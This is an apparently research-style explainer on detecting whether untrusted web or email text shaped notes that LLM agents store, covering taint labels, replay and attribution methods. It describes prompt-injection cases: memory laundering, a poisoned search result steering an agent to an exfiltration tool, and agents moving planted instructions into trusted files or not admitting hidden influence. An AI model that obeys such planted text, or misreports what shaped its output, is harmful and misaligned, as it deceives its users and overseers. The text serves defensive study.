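# Testing whether untrusted text shaped a note written by an AI agent

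## What the test has to decide

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a web search, a mailbox or a command line, that works through a task in many steps. The model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so agents store text for later use. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) lists the usual forms of this text: memory buffers, reflections on earlier attempts, and summaries reused in later steps. The research system Reflexion, for example, stores verbal feedback on its own attempts and uses it in later decisions. Here, a note is any text that an agent writes and stores for later use, whether a memory entry, a summary or an instruction to itself.

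Agents often write notes just after reading text from strangers, which makes notes a security problem. Anyone who controls a web page or sends an email can plant instructions in it for the agent to follow, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a note can carry the planted text further. The agent rewrites an outside observation as a memory that keeps the trigger for an action or the name of a target but reads like the user's own history or a confirmed procedure. Filtering for suspicious phrases does not solve this, because the rewritten note may not contain any. The stranger's text now has the user's authority, and the harm may not appear until later. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) built a test case on the memory library Mem0 in which the agent stores an attacker's document on one day and copies its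 content into a report three days later, and neither session looks wrong by itself.

Many proposed defences mark everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as suspect. This is safe but very broad, since it includes notes that the text did not affect. If a test could show that the untrusted text had no effect on a particular note, the system would have a reason to remove the mark.

### Taint labels and conservative propagation

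The marks come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that attaches labels such as these to data and checks them before any consequential action. A taint label records that a text may depend on untrusted sources. The system stores the label outside the model, so injected text cannot cause the model to drop it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft. A planner is the part of an agent that decides at each step whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. For integrity, FIDES needs only two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, and a rule for combining them, called the join (written ⊔). Under this rule, T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes a U gives U.

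In the basic version of the scheme, the user's request normally starts as T. Each tool result arrives with the label of its source, so a page from the public web arrives as U. The planner appends the result to the conversation history and joins the two labels. Whatever the model then produces takes the label of everything it had in front of it:

label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ)

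where m₁ to mₙ are the messages in the history. Before a consequential tool call, such as sending an email, the system compares the label with its policy and refuses the call if the label is U.

This rule, called conservative propagation, gives the output the least trusted label among its inputs. Costa and colleagues adopt it because they know of no precise way to carry labels through a language model. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University laboratory, gives the underlying reason, which is that any input token can influence any output token. Because the rule ignores content, it covers paraphrases and translations as well as verbatim copies, and even things the model left out. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks.

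FIDES can also postpone the taint by putting an untrusted result into a variable. The planner passes the variable from tool to tool without reading it, so the history stays at T. The planner can also have an isolated model read the variable and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and a policy may tolerate the single bit of influence in a yes-or-no answer. This helps little with a free-text note. If the agent needs the substance of a web page to write the note, either the planner or the isolated model has to read the page, and the resulting text is U in both cases.

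Stored notes also need labels that last beyond the run that wrote them. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of a run, and proposes attaching the label to the memory entry itself. Similarly, in *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across queries, a stored item keeps its label when a later query retrieves it. The label of an old note then enters the history of every run that reads the note.

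### Label creep

Suppose an agent reads one web page at its third step and works for another forty. Everything the model produces from the fourth step on is labelled U, including notes on matters the page never touched. Nothing later in the run can undo this, because joining U with more trusted text still gives U. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for its own system, where every update to a run's label leaves it at least as restrictive as before. The paper says that one untrusted read "permanently strands" the work that follows. If stored notes carry labels, the effect also outlasts the run, because an agent that reads a tainted note from the day before is tainted from then on, and so are the notes it writes.

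*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the established name for this, label creep. A test could at best reverse only one part of it, the spread of taint labels to texts that the untrusted context did not affect.

Better system design helps up to a point. *AgentKernel* (2026) observes that joining labels over a whole session would leave most of an agent's memory unusable, and proposes labelling each memory item separately so that one item's label does not spread to the others. This does not settle which label a new item should get when the agent wrote it with an untrusted page in view. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents on thousands of artificial tasks. A smaller share of tool calls ran under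 the restrictive label when there were more agents with more direct links between them, and when the sensitive tools were concentrated in particular agents. Labels still spread considerably even in the ideal layout, where agents exchange data only along the links that a task requires. The simulation used a secrecy label, which combines by the same rule as a trust label. It did not include a language model, so it shows how far labels spread but not how many of them were unwarranted.

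Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to that second number in *Sightline*. They examined model calls in open-source programs from 2,103 families of code repositories, and found that 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs that a program had inserted into a prompt did not reach the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them, or refused the request. For a single call the error is modest, since conservative propagation would be right about roughly six inputs in seven. But an agent makes many calls in a row, and one unwarranted label passes to everything downstream. In an agent, their tool removed about half of the labels that came from inputs that had not reached the output. Neither figure is specific to notes, and the share for notes could be quite different.

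### The backup note

Consider an invented case. A company's nightly backup keeps failing, and an employee asks an agent to repair it and to leave a note for the agent that will supervise the next run. The agent reads the request and the company runbook, a document of standing procedures. Both are trusted. It then reads a forum page about the same error, which is untrusted. The repair involves reinstalling the backup program, and the resulting backup note has four features of interest:

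- (a) It gives the start time of the job, 02:30, which appears only in the runbook.
- (b) It gives a limit on disk use, 80 per cent, which appears both in the runbook and on the forum page.
- (c) It names a mirror, a server that holds copies of the program for download, which appears only on the forum page.
- (d) It contains no checksum step. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and comparing it with the published value reveals a damaged or altered copy. The runbook requires the comparison after every download, but someone on the forum called it obsolete, and the agent left it out.

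Under conservative propagation, the note's label is T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U, which applies to both the start time and the mirror. This is label creep for the start time, but the caution is reasonable for the rest of the note. Although no line of the note looks like an attack, an agent that followed it would download software from an address that a stranger supplied and skip the one check that might expose a doctored copy.

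### Four questions in place of one

To ask whether the forum page "influenced" the backup note is to ask several things at once. The note might have come out differently without the page, or it might visibly reflect the page. The system's rules might or might not have allowed the page to play that part. And the note might be true or false, wherever its content came from. The answers do not line up:

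| Part of the note | Different without the page? | Visibly reflects the page? | Did the rules allow the influence? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Start time | No | No | No influence to allow | Yes, if the runbook is current |
| (b) Disk limit | No | Yes | Probably; the runbook has the same limit | Probably |
| (c) Mirror | Yes | Yes | Depends on the policy | Unknown until someone checks the mirror |
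| (d) Missing checksum step | Yes | Borderline | Almost certainly not | Unknown; the step may really be obsolete |

The first column is but-for dependence. A part of the note depends on the forum page in this sense if the agent would have written something else without the page. Cai and colleagues apply the same test to tool calls. In one of their cases, a poisoned search result redirects an agent to a tool that sends data to an attacker. Their auditor replaces the search result with neutral content and checks whether the call would still occur. Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on identical inputs can produce different notes, and the test must therefore compare probabilities. The mirror depends on the page if P(mirror in note | full context) differs from P(mirror in note | trusted context alone).

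The answer also depends on whether the test covers the whole note or only part of it. The backup note as a whole depends on the forum page, because of (c) and (d), but its start time does not, assuming the agent would have recorded it anyway. If the forum page had prompted the agent to mention start times, (a) would depend on the page too, even though every digit came from the runbook.

The second column is reach, an idea from research on programs that call language models. *Sightline* (Xu et al.) defines it for a single recorded model call: an input reaches the output if the output visibly reflects the input's content. The output may copy or transform that content, or the content may determine a decision, a selection, a computed value, the format or a quantity such as length. A reader can therefore check for reach by comparing the two texts, without rerunning the model.

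Text can reach a note without but-for dependence, and the reverse is also possible. The disk limit reaches the note from the forum page, since the note repeats what the page contains, but removing the page would not change the limit in the note because the runbook gives the same number. Removing only the runbook would not change it either. This overdetermination is a problem for any test that works by removal, because a tester who removes each source separately could wrongly conclude that the limit came from neither.

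The missing checksum step is the opposite case, because it depends on the forum page but nothing in the note's wording reflects that page. Whether it counts as reach depends on the definition. The *Sightline* definition includes decisions that the input determines, and leaving out a step is a decision, so a reader comparing the runbook, the forum page and the note could fairly count the omission as reach. An earlier definition fits the omission less well. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, ask whether the content of an input "manifests in the output". Under their scheme, an input that only provokes the model to refuse does not reach the output, even though the model might well have answered without it. They also report errors in which their labellers marked a system prompt as ignored when it had shaped the style of the text. For notes, then, a verdict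 of "no reach" can be correct by definition even when the input had a real effect.

The third column covers permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may legitimately need to follow external documentation, and that a system can allow this through endorsement, which means deliberately treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A policy can also permit untrusted data to influence only part of an action. For example, one FIDES policy requires a message's recipient to come from a trusted context but lets the body draw on a web search. Similarly, a company might allow a forum page to suggest a mirror but not to determine the server from which software is installed. Measuring influence can't settle whether it was permitted, because that depends on the policy.

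Truth, the last column, is independent of the other three. The runbook may be out of date, in which case the start time is wrong although no untrusted text influenced it. The mirror may be genuine, so a note can be correct even if its content came from an untrusted source. Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all of their data is trusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agent behaviour, separates causal dependence from evidential support for a related reason: a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Passing a test for influence therefore does not show that a note is accurate.

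### What a system can do with the answer

A system can use a test either to keep the original note under a better label or to replace the note. *Sightline* leaves the model's output unchanged and computes its label without the inputs it classifies as unused. Siddiqui and colleagues' method replaces the note, using a wrapper around the model. The wrapper first runs the model on the full context, then looks for a more trusted subset of that context that would serve about as well for producing the same output. It runs the model again on that subset alone, discards the original text, and returns the new text with the new label.

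Errors do more harm when the system keeps the original note than when it replaces it. If the test misses an influence in a note that is kept, the stranger's contribution stays in circulation, now under a trusted label. When the system replaces the note, a miss mainly reduces quality, because the new note came from the trusted context alone, provided that this context was free of the page's effects.

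No system should keep the whole backup note under a trusted label, because the note includes the mirror. A system could test each line separately and relabel those that pass, which would clear the start time and perhaps the disk limit. But this test would not catch the missing checksum step, because there is no line for it to examine, and the next agent would receive a trusted procedure without its safety check. Regenerating the note from the request and the runbook should restore the check. It would also remove the mirror, which is a loss if the mirror was genuine and the usual download server had caused the backup to fail.

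## Recording how the note was written and marking what the untrusted text touched

To find out whether the forum page shaped the backup note, a tester has to reconstruct the model's input from when it wrote the note, change one thing in it, and see what the model writes instead. Ordinary activity logs rarely contain enough to reconstruct that input, so the system has to save it when the agent writes the note.

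### What to store with each note

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool for finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong. The tool works from the exact state before each step: the system prompt, the definitions of the tools and the full message history. A record for testing notes needs all of this and a little more:

- the context word for word, with marks showing where each source begins and ends
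- the model version and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words
- every tool call with its arguments and result, including failed attempts
- the earlier notes that the agent read, with their taint labels and links to their own records

It is easy to lose the record of where text came from. When a conversation grows too long, many coding agents compact it by having the model write a summary and continue from that. In the agents that *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examined, the summary format has no field for origin, so a line from a downloaded file looks the same as a line the user typed. This happens at every compaction, even without an attack. Afterwards, a tester cannot remove the forum page from the context, because nothing shows which words came from it.

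Logs can show the wrong settings without anyone noticing. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends recording both the settings that the program was supposed to send to the model's provider and the ones it actually sent. In that study, the logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature of zero, although the requests had not set a temperature. The test program had also overwritten some logs with empty tool results, so nobody could later check the outputs against the evidence.

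Even a complete record does not make a run repeatable. Shah notes that hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. A tester therefore needs to know how much the note varies between runs on the same input. In one of Khatchadourian's set-ups, an agent handling data errors reached the same decision in all three trials for 84 per cent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26 per cent.

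The record also needs protection from the agent, since injected text could lead the agent to alter it. Wang and colleagues found few systems that report any safeguard against tampering with their traces.

### Descendant text

Given such a record, the obvious test is to delete the forum page from the saved context and have the model write the note again. The trouble is that the page may already have shaped other text in that context. Suppose that, between reading the page and writing the backup note, the agent added the following:

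- reasoning in which it concluded that the checksum step was obsolete
- an interim summary of its plan, which names the mirror
- results from a search of the software maker's documentation, a trusted site, for advice on installing from a mirror

All of this is descendant text, meaning anything the agent wrote or fetched after reading the untrusted text and possibly because of it. Deleting the forum page does not remove it. The search results are the hardest to catch, because they come entirely from trusted sites and a filter based on source would keep them. But the agent ran that search because of the forum page, so whoever wrote the page influenced which trusted text the model read.

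*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a defence against prompt injection. The system looks for untrusted text that appears to be driving a consequential action, cleans that text, and has the agent decide again. Cleaning the text was sometimes not enough, because the agent's earlier reasoning still contained the injected aim and could lead the model back to it. The system therefore also replaces all reasoning after the injected text with a placeholder. Averaged over models and attacks, 0.29 per cent of attacks succeeded with this step and 1.75 per cent without it. The difference is small in absolute terms, but cleaning had already stopped most attacks. These figures cover only hijacked actions. A detail such as the name of a mirror may survive in reasoning more often, since it looks harmless and the model is less likely to reject it.

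*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) isolates the mechanism by keeping the question fixed and inserting a hint at the start of the model's reasoning, which the model then continued as if the hint were its own. The experimenters checked whether the answer now omitted an item that it had included without the hint, an omission much like the missing checksum step. The inserted text changed the answers, and the models did not admit this when asked about the omission. Asking an agent why it left something out is therefore a poor substitute for a test.

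Descendant text can survive outside the visible context. Model servers store intermediate results in a KV cache so they don't have to process the same text twice. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) shows that content that a rollback removed from the request can persist in this cache and still affect the model. A clean replay therefore needs a fresh cache as well as a clean prompt.

### Two depths of replay

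A shallow replay reruns only the call that wrote the note. A deep replay returns to the point just before the first untrusted read and reruns the whole episode from there. Let c be the trusted text that the agent had read before the forum page, x the page itself, and d(x) the descendant text. The symbol ∅ means that the page is missing or that neutral text stands in its place. The notes then come from these distributions:

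original note: P(note | c, x, d(x))

shallow replay: P(note | c, ∅, d(x))

deep replay: P(note | c, ∅, d(∅))

A shallow replay removes the page but keeps everything it led to in the context, so it measures the page's direct effect. A deep replay measures the total effect, because the agent also reasons and searches again without the page. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a single model answering questions, between changing the context before the model reasons and changing it afterwards.

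In a shallow replay of the backup note, the model sees the request, the runbook, a gap where the forum page was, and all three pieces of descendant text. The new note will probably still include the mirror, which appears in the interim summary, and still omit the checksum step, which is described as obsolete in the reasoning. A tester who compared the two notes would wrongly conclude that the page had not influenced either the mirror or the missing checksum step. If the system then stored the new note as clean, it would label the mirror as trusted.

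Shallow replay can also produce false alarms, because the remaining text may refer to a page that is no longer there. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) studied various ways of deleting coding agents' earlier text. When deletion left fragments behind, one agent sometimes mistook them for damage to the code and tried to repair it. Removing whole turns and leaving an explicit notice seems safer, although this explanation of the agent's behavior rests on a reading of its logs.

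The error of a shallow replay tends to grow with the amount of text between the untrusted read and the note. *AgentSentry* (2026), another defence against injection, keeps this distance short. It saves a snapshot whenever a tool returns a result, then reruns the next decision from that snapshot, once with the original content and once with the cleaned content, while holding the rest of the state fixed. At that point the agent has not yet written anything influenced by the newest result, though it may have written text influenced by earlier untrusted results.

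In a deep replay, the agent has only the failing backup, the request and the runbook. It may well download the program from the usual server and include the checksum step, in which case the replay reveals both effects of the page. But the agent also makes every later decision again, so the new note might omit the start time only because the agent happened to write a shorter one. Shah describes this confound, in which rerunning from an early, irrelevant step can appear to change the outcome because the rerun also resamples the later step that mattered. The fair comparison is between several reruns with the page and several without it.

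Shah's tool looks for the decisive step by redrawing each step in turn and picking the latest one where this changes the outcome more than chance would explain. For the backup note, that step might be when the agent settled on the mirror. The method found the right step in small artificial examples with known answers, but these are far simpler than a real repair.

Deep replay also has to account for changes since the original run. The backup program now works, so an agent that inspected the live server would find nothing to fix. The tester must restore a copy of the server or supply recorded tool results, but recorded results don't cover any new calls the agent makes. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that answers every call before a chosen step from the log, stops if a request differs from the recorded one, and runs everything after that step live. It guarantees a faithful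 reconstruction only up to that step, and only if outside state has been reset or isolated. *Chronicle* (2026) lets a developer choose which calls to run live. It reproduced six recorded failures identically 20 times each, but without calling a model, so these replays confirm the record and cannot test whether the untrusted text influenced the note.

Some agents can already rewind, but they deliberately keep something from the abandoned attempt to help them finish the task. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an earlier state together with a new summary of rejected hypotheses and alternative strategies, and *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) carries back a lesson about what went wrong. In a test of influence, such a summary or lesson is descendant text and would spoil the result.

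Using a deep replay's note as a replacement can also mislead the next agent. If the original agent actually reinstalled the program from the forum's mirror, a clean note saying that it used the usual server would be false, and the next agent would have no reason to suspect the copy now running.

### Carrying lineage from one session to the next

Both depths of replay require the tester to know where untrusted text entered, which may have been weeks earlier, through a note that the agent has since reread and summarised. The system therefore needs lineage, a record of which texts each stored text came from. In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar gives every stored object the identifiers of its parents, so a program can follow the links from a suspect web page to every note that may descend from it. If a system counts everything in the model's context as a parent, the extra links bring back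 label creep.

Missing links are more dangerous than extra ones. A link can go missing whenever an agent rewrites untrusted text as a new memory, which is the case *MemLineage* uses to test its own lineage. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model might refuse a malicious instruction yet leave it in memory. A refusal is therefore no evidence that the note is clean. The paper also found that agents sometimes moved risky instructions into more trusted files, where the instructions have more authority.

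*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) shows why a system needs links from a source record to the summaries derived from it. A model could still recover deleted information from earlier summaries when only the source record was removed, but could recover nothing once all the record's descendants were removed too. This is a best case, because the benchmark's lineage was complete by design. In practice, a system that condenses its memory into lossy summaries destroys the links that a deletion would have to follow, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory.

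### NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint, an auditor built by Cai and colleagues, combines lineage with a test for influence. It examines finished runs for paths from sources (tools that may return an attacker's text) to sinks (tools whose use has consequences). It records these paths in a provenance graph, where each node is a tool call and each edge carries a taint label, a confidence score and the type of evidence for the link. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the note. It gives a verdict only when the agent calls a sink, not when the note is saved or retrieved.

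The audit then looks for copied content by checking for a random marker that NeuroTaint had added to the source, overlapping strings, similar meaning, and similarity to individual passages of a long source. A marker that appears in the sink is strong evidence, but its absence means little. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) planted random strings and absurd claims where a model could read them, and the model never repeated any of them.

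If the audit finds no copied content, it applies its but-for test to the decision, replacing the source with neutral content. The replacement, such as a message that a search found nothing, keeps the original format and adds no new instruction. According to the published prompt, a language model then compares the two contexts and predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. One worked example describes querying the agent again, but the prompt requires only a prediction, and the confidence score is that model's own estimate. The prompt also specifies that the contexts are identical apart from the source, so any text derived from the source remains, and the test can miss the same cases as a shallow replay.

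For the backup note, a user could define saving a note as a sink. The content check would probably find the mirror. But the audit would then stop before reaching the missing checksum step, because it tests for influence on decisions only when it has found no copied content.

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled this kind of flow, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks, and in half of them the untrusted content is meant to reach or influence the sink. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real flows found.

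| | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

Wang and colleagues designed the detector, the scenarios and the labels themselves. Two team members independently reviewed the scenario templates, and the team fixed the labels before comparing the detectors, which guards against some bias. But all 20 frameworks share a set of templates, so the 400 scenarios amount to far fewer than 400 independent cases. The team also says the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

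The comparison with FIDES also needs care, because FIDES is designed to block risky flows and so treats any path from source to sink as a warning. It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, but excluding those increases its F1 only to about 0.58. On two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the systems scored almost the same, but those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows of information.

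For relabelling notes, the kind of false alarm matters more than the total number. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the output resembles the untrusted source without coming from it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. The disk limit in the backup note is a similar case, because the runbook and the forum page both give it. NeuroTaint would probably leave such lines tainted, which is safe but does little to reduce label creep.

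TaintBench labels record what each scenario was meant to do, even when a particular run turned out differently. NeuroTaint's recall, the share of flows it found, was 0.935 in the main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, but fell to 0.547 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models often refuse before reaching the sink, which leaves no flow to find. Because the labels still count a flow in those runs, the recall score doesn't separate refusals from real misses.

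The benchmark leaves out attacks through images and hidden characters. More importantly for notes, the audit begins only when the agent calls a sink, so it misses cases where a page has led the agent not to do something.

### Repairing stored notes

Lineage also lets operators correct notes after a source turns out to be malicious. In Uyar's method, an operator names the suspect source and the system revokes every stored note that descends from it. The system then reruns only the steps that wrote those notes, with the revoked inputs removed or replaced by clean versions. If the suspect source also shaped the course of the run in a way that clean inputs cannot fix, the system rolls back to an earlier checkpoint and reruns everything after it. The backup note might well require this rollback, because the forum page shaped the agent's repair as well as the wording of the note.

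Uyar proves that the repaired notes do not depend on the revoked source if four conditions hold. All influence between sessions must pass through stored objects, the lineage must be complete, the list of suspects must include every compromised source, and the replay must be deterministic. Replay with hosted models is not deterministic. Random variation would not by itself bring the revoked text back, but it could make the rebuilt notes differ from run to run.

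The main experiment used eight chains of tasks and a rule-based stand-in for the model. When notes were stored as separate entries, selective replay and rollback both stopped the explicit attacks and kept 75 per cent of the useful information, while deletion kept none. Selective replay needed 9 additional model calls, compared with 17 for rollback. When notes were stored as one rolling summary, selective replay always fell back to rollback and so saved no model calls. A smaller test used a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, on two of the chains. The attack persisted in all six runs without repair and in none of the six with it. In one chain, a planted note sent the agent to a restricted file whenever a user asked about travel expenses. Revoking four stored objects and rerunning two writes stopped this behaviour and preserved a legitimate fact about expense limits.

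Uyar's system does not look for the malicious source. *ElephantAgent* (2026) gave this job to a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which read a verified history of each session. The model identified the step where the injected text had entered in all 10 attacked sessions and flagged none of the 10 clean ones. ElephantAgent then restored the checkpoint before that step. However, all 10 attacks followed a single scenario.

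Notes that mix good and bad content are harder to repair. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a poisoned memory, and deleting entries by untrusted source worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. No automatic method that spared the rest of the memory could repair an entry that mixed a malicious instruction with legitimate content, because deleting the instruction also deleted the true fact beside it. The system sets such entries aside for a person to review. The backup note could need the same review, since it contains both a correct start time and a stranger's mirror.

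## Scoring the influence of each source on a finished note

A replay produces a new note, which can differ from the original by chance alone. To avoid this, a tester can measure how likely the model was to write the original note instead of generating a new one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester runs the saved context and the finished note through the model together and records the probability of each token in the note. If the note becomes much less likely when a source is removed from the context, that source contributed to it.

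### Leave-one-out scores

The most direct method removes one source at a time. For a source X in the full context C, the leave-one-out score is

score(X) = log P(note | C) − log P(note | C without X)

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithms add up and the tester can split the score by sentence. The probability of each sentence then depends on the context and on the sentences of the note that come before it. For the backup note, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones):

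| Part of the note | log P, full context | log P, no forum page | Score of forum page | log P, no runbook | Score of runbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Start time | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −7.3 | 6.9 |
| (b) Disk limit | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| (c) Mirror | −0.9 | −14.9 | 14.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| (d) Missing checksum step | – | – | none | – | none |
| Whole note | −1.8 | −15.9 | 14.1 | −9.0 | 7.2 |

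A score of 14 means the sentence about the mirror is about 1.2 million times less likely without the forum page. Removing the page doesn't change the likelihood of the start time, but removing the runbook makes it about a thousand times less likely. The disk limit scores almost zero for both sources because removing either one leaves enough other information to produce it.

The missing checksum step has no score, because there are no words to score, but the omission may raise the score of the text that follows. Suppose another sentence comes after the one about the mirror. With the forum page in its context, the model writes that sentence next with probability 0.9. Without the page, it would usually mention the checksum first, so the probability is only 0.3. The first word of the sentence then scores log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1, and the tester sees a slight influence on a harmless line.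 A tester could insert the runbook's checksum instruction before that sentence and compare the instruction's probability with and without the page, but only if they already suspect it is missing.

The table assumes that the tester removed both the page and its descendant text, so that the interim summary could not supply the mirror. This comparison still differs from a deep replay. In the earlier notation, the tester computes P(note | c, ∅, ∅), while a deep replay has d(∅) in the last place, which is the text of what the agent would have thought and looked up without the page. The tester cannot get that text from a fixed note.

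Influence can also pass from one sentence of the note to the next. If the note mentions the mirror twice, the second mention will score near zero, because the model can copy the name from the first. A system that relabels line by line would therefore have to keep the taint label on any line that builds on a tainted one.

Long texts tend to produce larger differences than short ones, so Kim and colleagues divide the score by the number of tokens. For notes, this can hide a source's influence on a short but important detail. A drop of 14 averages only 0.07 per token over a 200-token note, so scoring each sentence separately is better.

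### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs a separate pass through the model for every source, which becomes expensive when each sentence of the context counts as a source. It also never removes two sources together, so it cannot find the origin of the disk limit. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once, at random, and work out the separate effects afterwards:

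1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and choose the statement to explain.
2. Pick a random subset of the sources to keep. Every subset is equally likely, so each source stays with probability one half.
3. Compute the probability p of the original statement given this reduced context.
4. Convert p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, which suits a model that adds up weights.
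5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times, and fit the equation below to the results.
6. Read each weight as the influence of its source.

logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it was removed, wᵢ is the weight of that source, and b is a constant. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences of the context, and it means the method can use fewer measurements than there are sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

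For the disk limit, suppose the model writes "80 per cent" only once in a thousand runs when it has neither the runbook nor the forum page. If these are the only two sources, random removal takes out both a quarter of the time, and the logit then falls from about 0.4 to −6.9. Fitting the equation without the penalty to the four possible cases gives the forum page a weight of about 3.6 and the runbook about 3.8. ContextCite would therefore detect two sources that leave-one-out misses.

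But we can't tell from the weights that either source was enough by itself. The fit would return the same two weights if the sources' effects added up, with each contributing part of what the model needed. The difference matters for relabelling because the note would be the same without the page if either source was enough, but might change if each contributed only part.

ContextCite looks for the sources that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If the agent misread a passage of the forum page, that passage should still get a high weight. If the model wrote something from its training rather than the context, no source should get much weight.

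### Longer contexts

An agent's context can hold far more text than the articles on which ContextCite was first tried. *TracLLM* (2025) keeps the idea of changing the context and measuring the output, but prunes the search so that it spends less effort on irrelevant text. It also works with existing scoring methods. According to Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, it combines leave-one-out with two others:

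- Single-text scoring gives the model one source alone and computes the probability of the output. Both the runbook and the forum page would score highly for the disk limit, since each is enough by itself.
- The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the difference that a source makes over the possible sets of other sources. For the disk limit, the page adds 0.1 to the log-probability when the runbook is present and 6.2 when it is not, which averages to about 3.2. The runbook's value is almost the same.

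Computing an exact Shapley value is impractical with many sources because each added source doubles the number of possible sets. Testers therefore estimate the value from samples.

Wang and colleagues raise a further problem with all scores based on probability. The probability of an output can change with the length of the context as well as its content, so deleting a long web page might change a note's score even if the page did not influence the note.

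### Deleting the page or replacing it

The result of every removal test depends on what replaces the removed source. ContextCite deletes the text, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe as a design choice, and they give a placeholder as one alternative. NeuroTaint substitutes neutral content in the same format. A tester could also use a different page on the same subject. Each choice compares the original run with a different hypothetical run, so the scores can differ without any of them being wrong.

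Deleting the forum page simulates a run in which the agent never received it. But if the request for the page stays in the history, that request has no response. Replacing the page with neutral text, such as a message that it failed to load, keeps a response in place, but that message may also affect the model's output. For example, the model might be more likely to warn the next agent that it found no outside advice, which would make the original wording less likely for a reason unrelated to the page's content.

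Alternative text can change the score much more. Suppose the tester replaces the forum page with one that recommends a disk limit of 90 per cent. The context now contains two conflicting figures, and the probability that the model writes 80 per cent might fall from 0.61 to 0.35. The score would then be 0.55, compared with 0.1 after deletion. The agent did not need the forum page for its figure, but a page that disagreed with the runbook could have changed what it wrote. Replacement can also understate the forum page's influence, as with the mirror. If the replacement page happens to name the same mirror, the score is close to zero, although the agent learned of the mirror only from the forum.

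The right choice depends on what the taint label is for. To find out whether this particular page shaped this note, the tester should delete the page or replace it with neutral text, and preferably try both. To find out whether a stranger could have changed the note by writing something else, the tester needs more than one alternative page, since each covers only one thing the stranger might have written.

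### Attention weights

Removal tests treat the model as a black box. Other methods use its internal calculations, such as attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens to work out the next one. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of one among the tokens so far. Without removing anything, a tester could average the weights from the note back to the forum page and treat the result as the page's influence.

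This plain average is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, it did nearly as well as ContextCite itself on one small model, Llama-3-8B, but poorly on another, Phi-3-mini. One reason is that different attention heads do different jobs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a model using a match report to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances in the report, which the answer needs, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words.

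Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

score(source) = θ₁A₁ + θ₂A₂ + … + θ_H A_H

where A₁ is the attention that head 1 pays to the source while the model writes the note, θ₁ is the coefficient of that head, and H is the number of heads in the whole model. The coefficients come from removal tests. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random removals and measured the probability of the original output. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these probabilities. To remove a source, they blocked every head from attending to it, which leaves the remaining tokens in their original positions. The training takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but afterwards a new note requires no removals. A different model would need its own coefficients.

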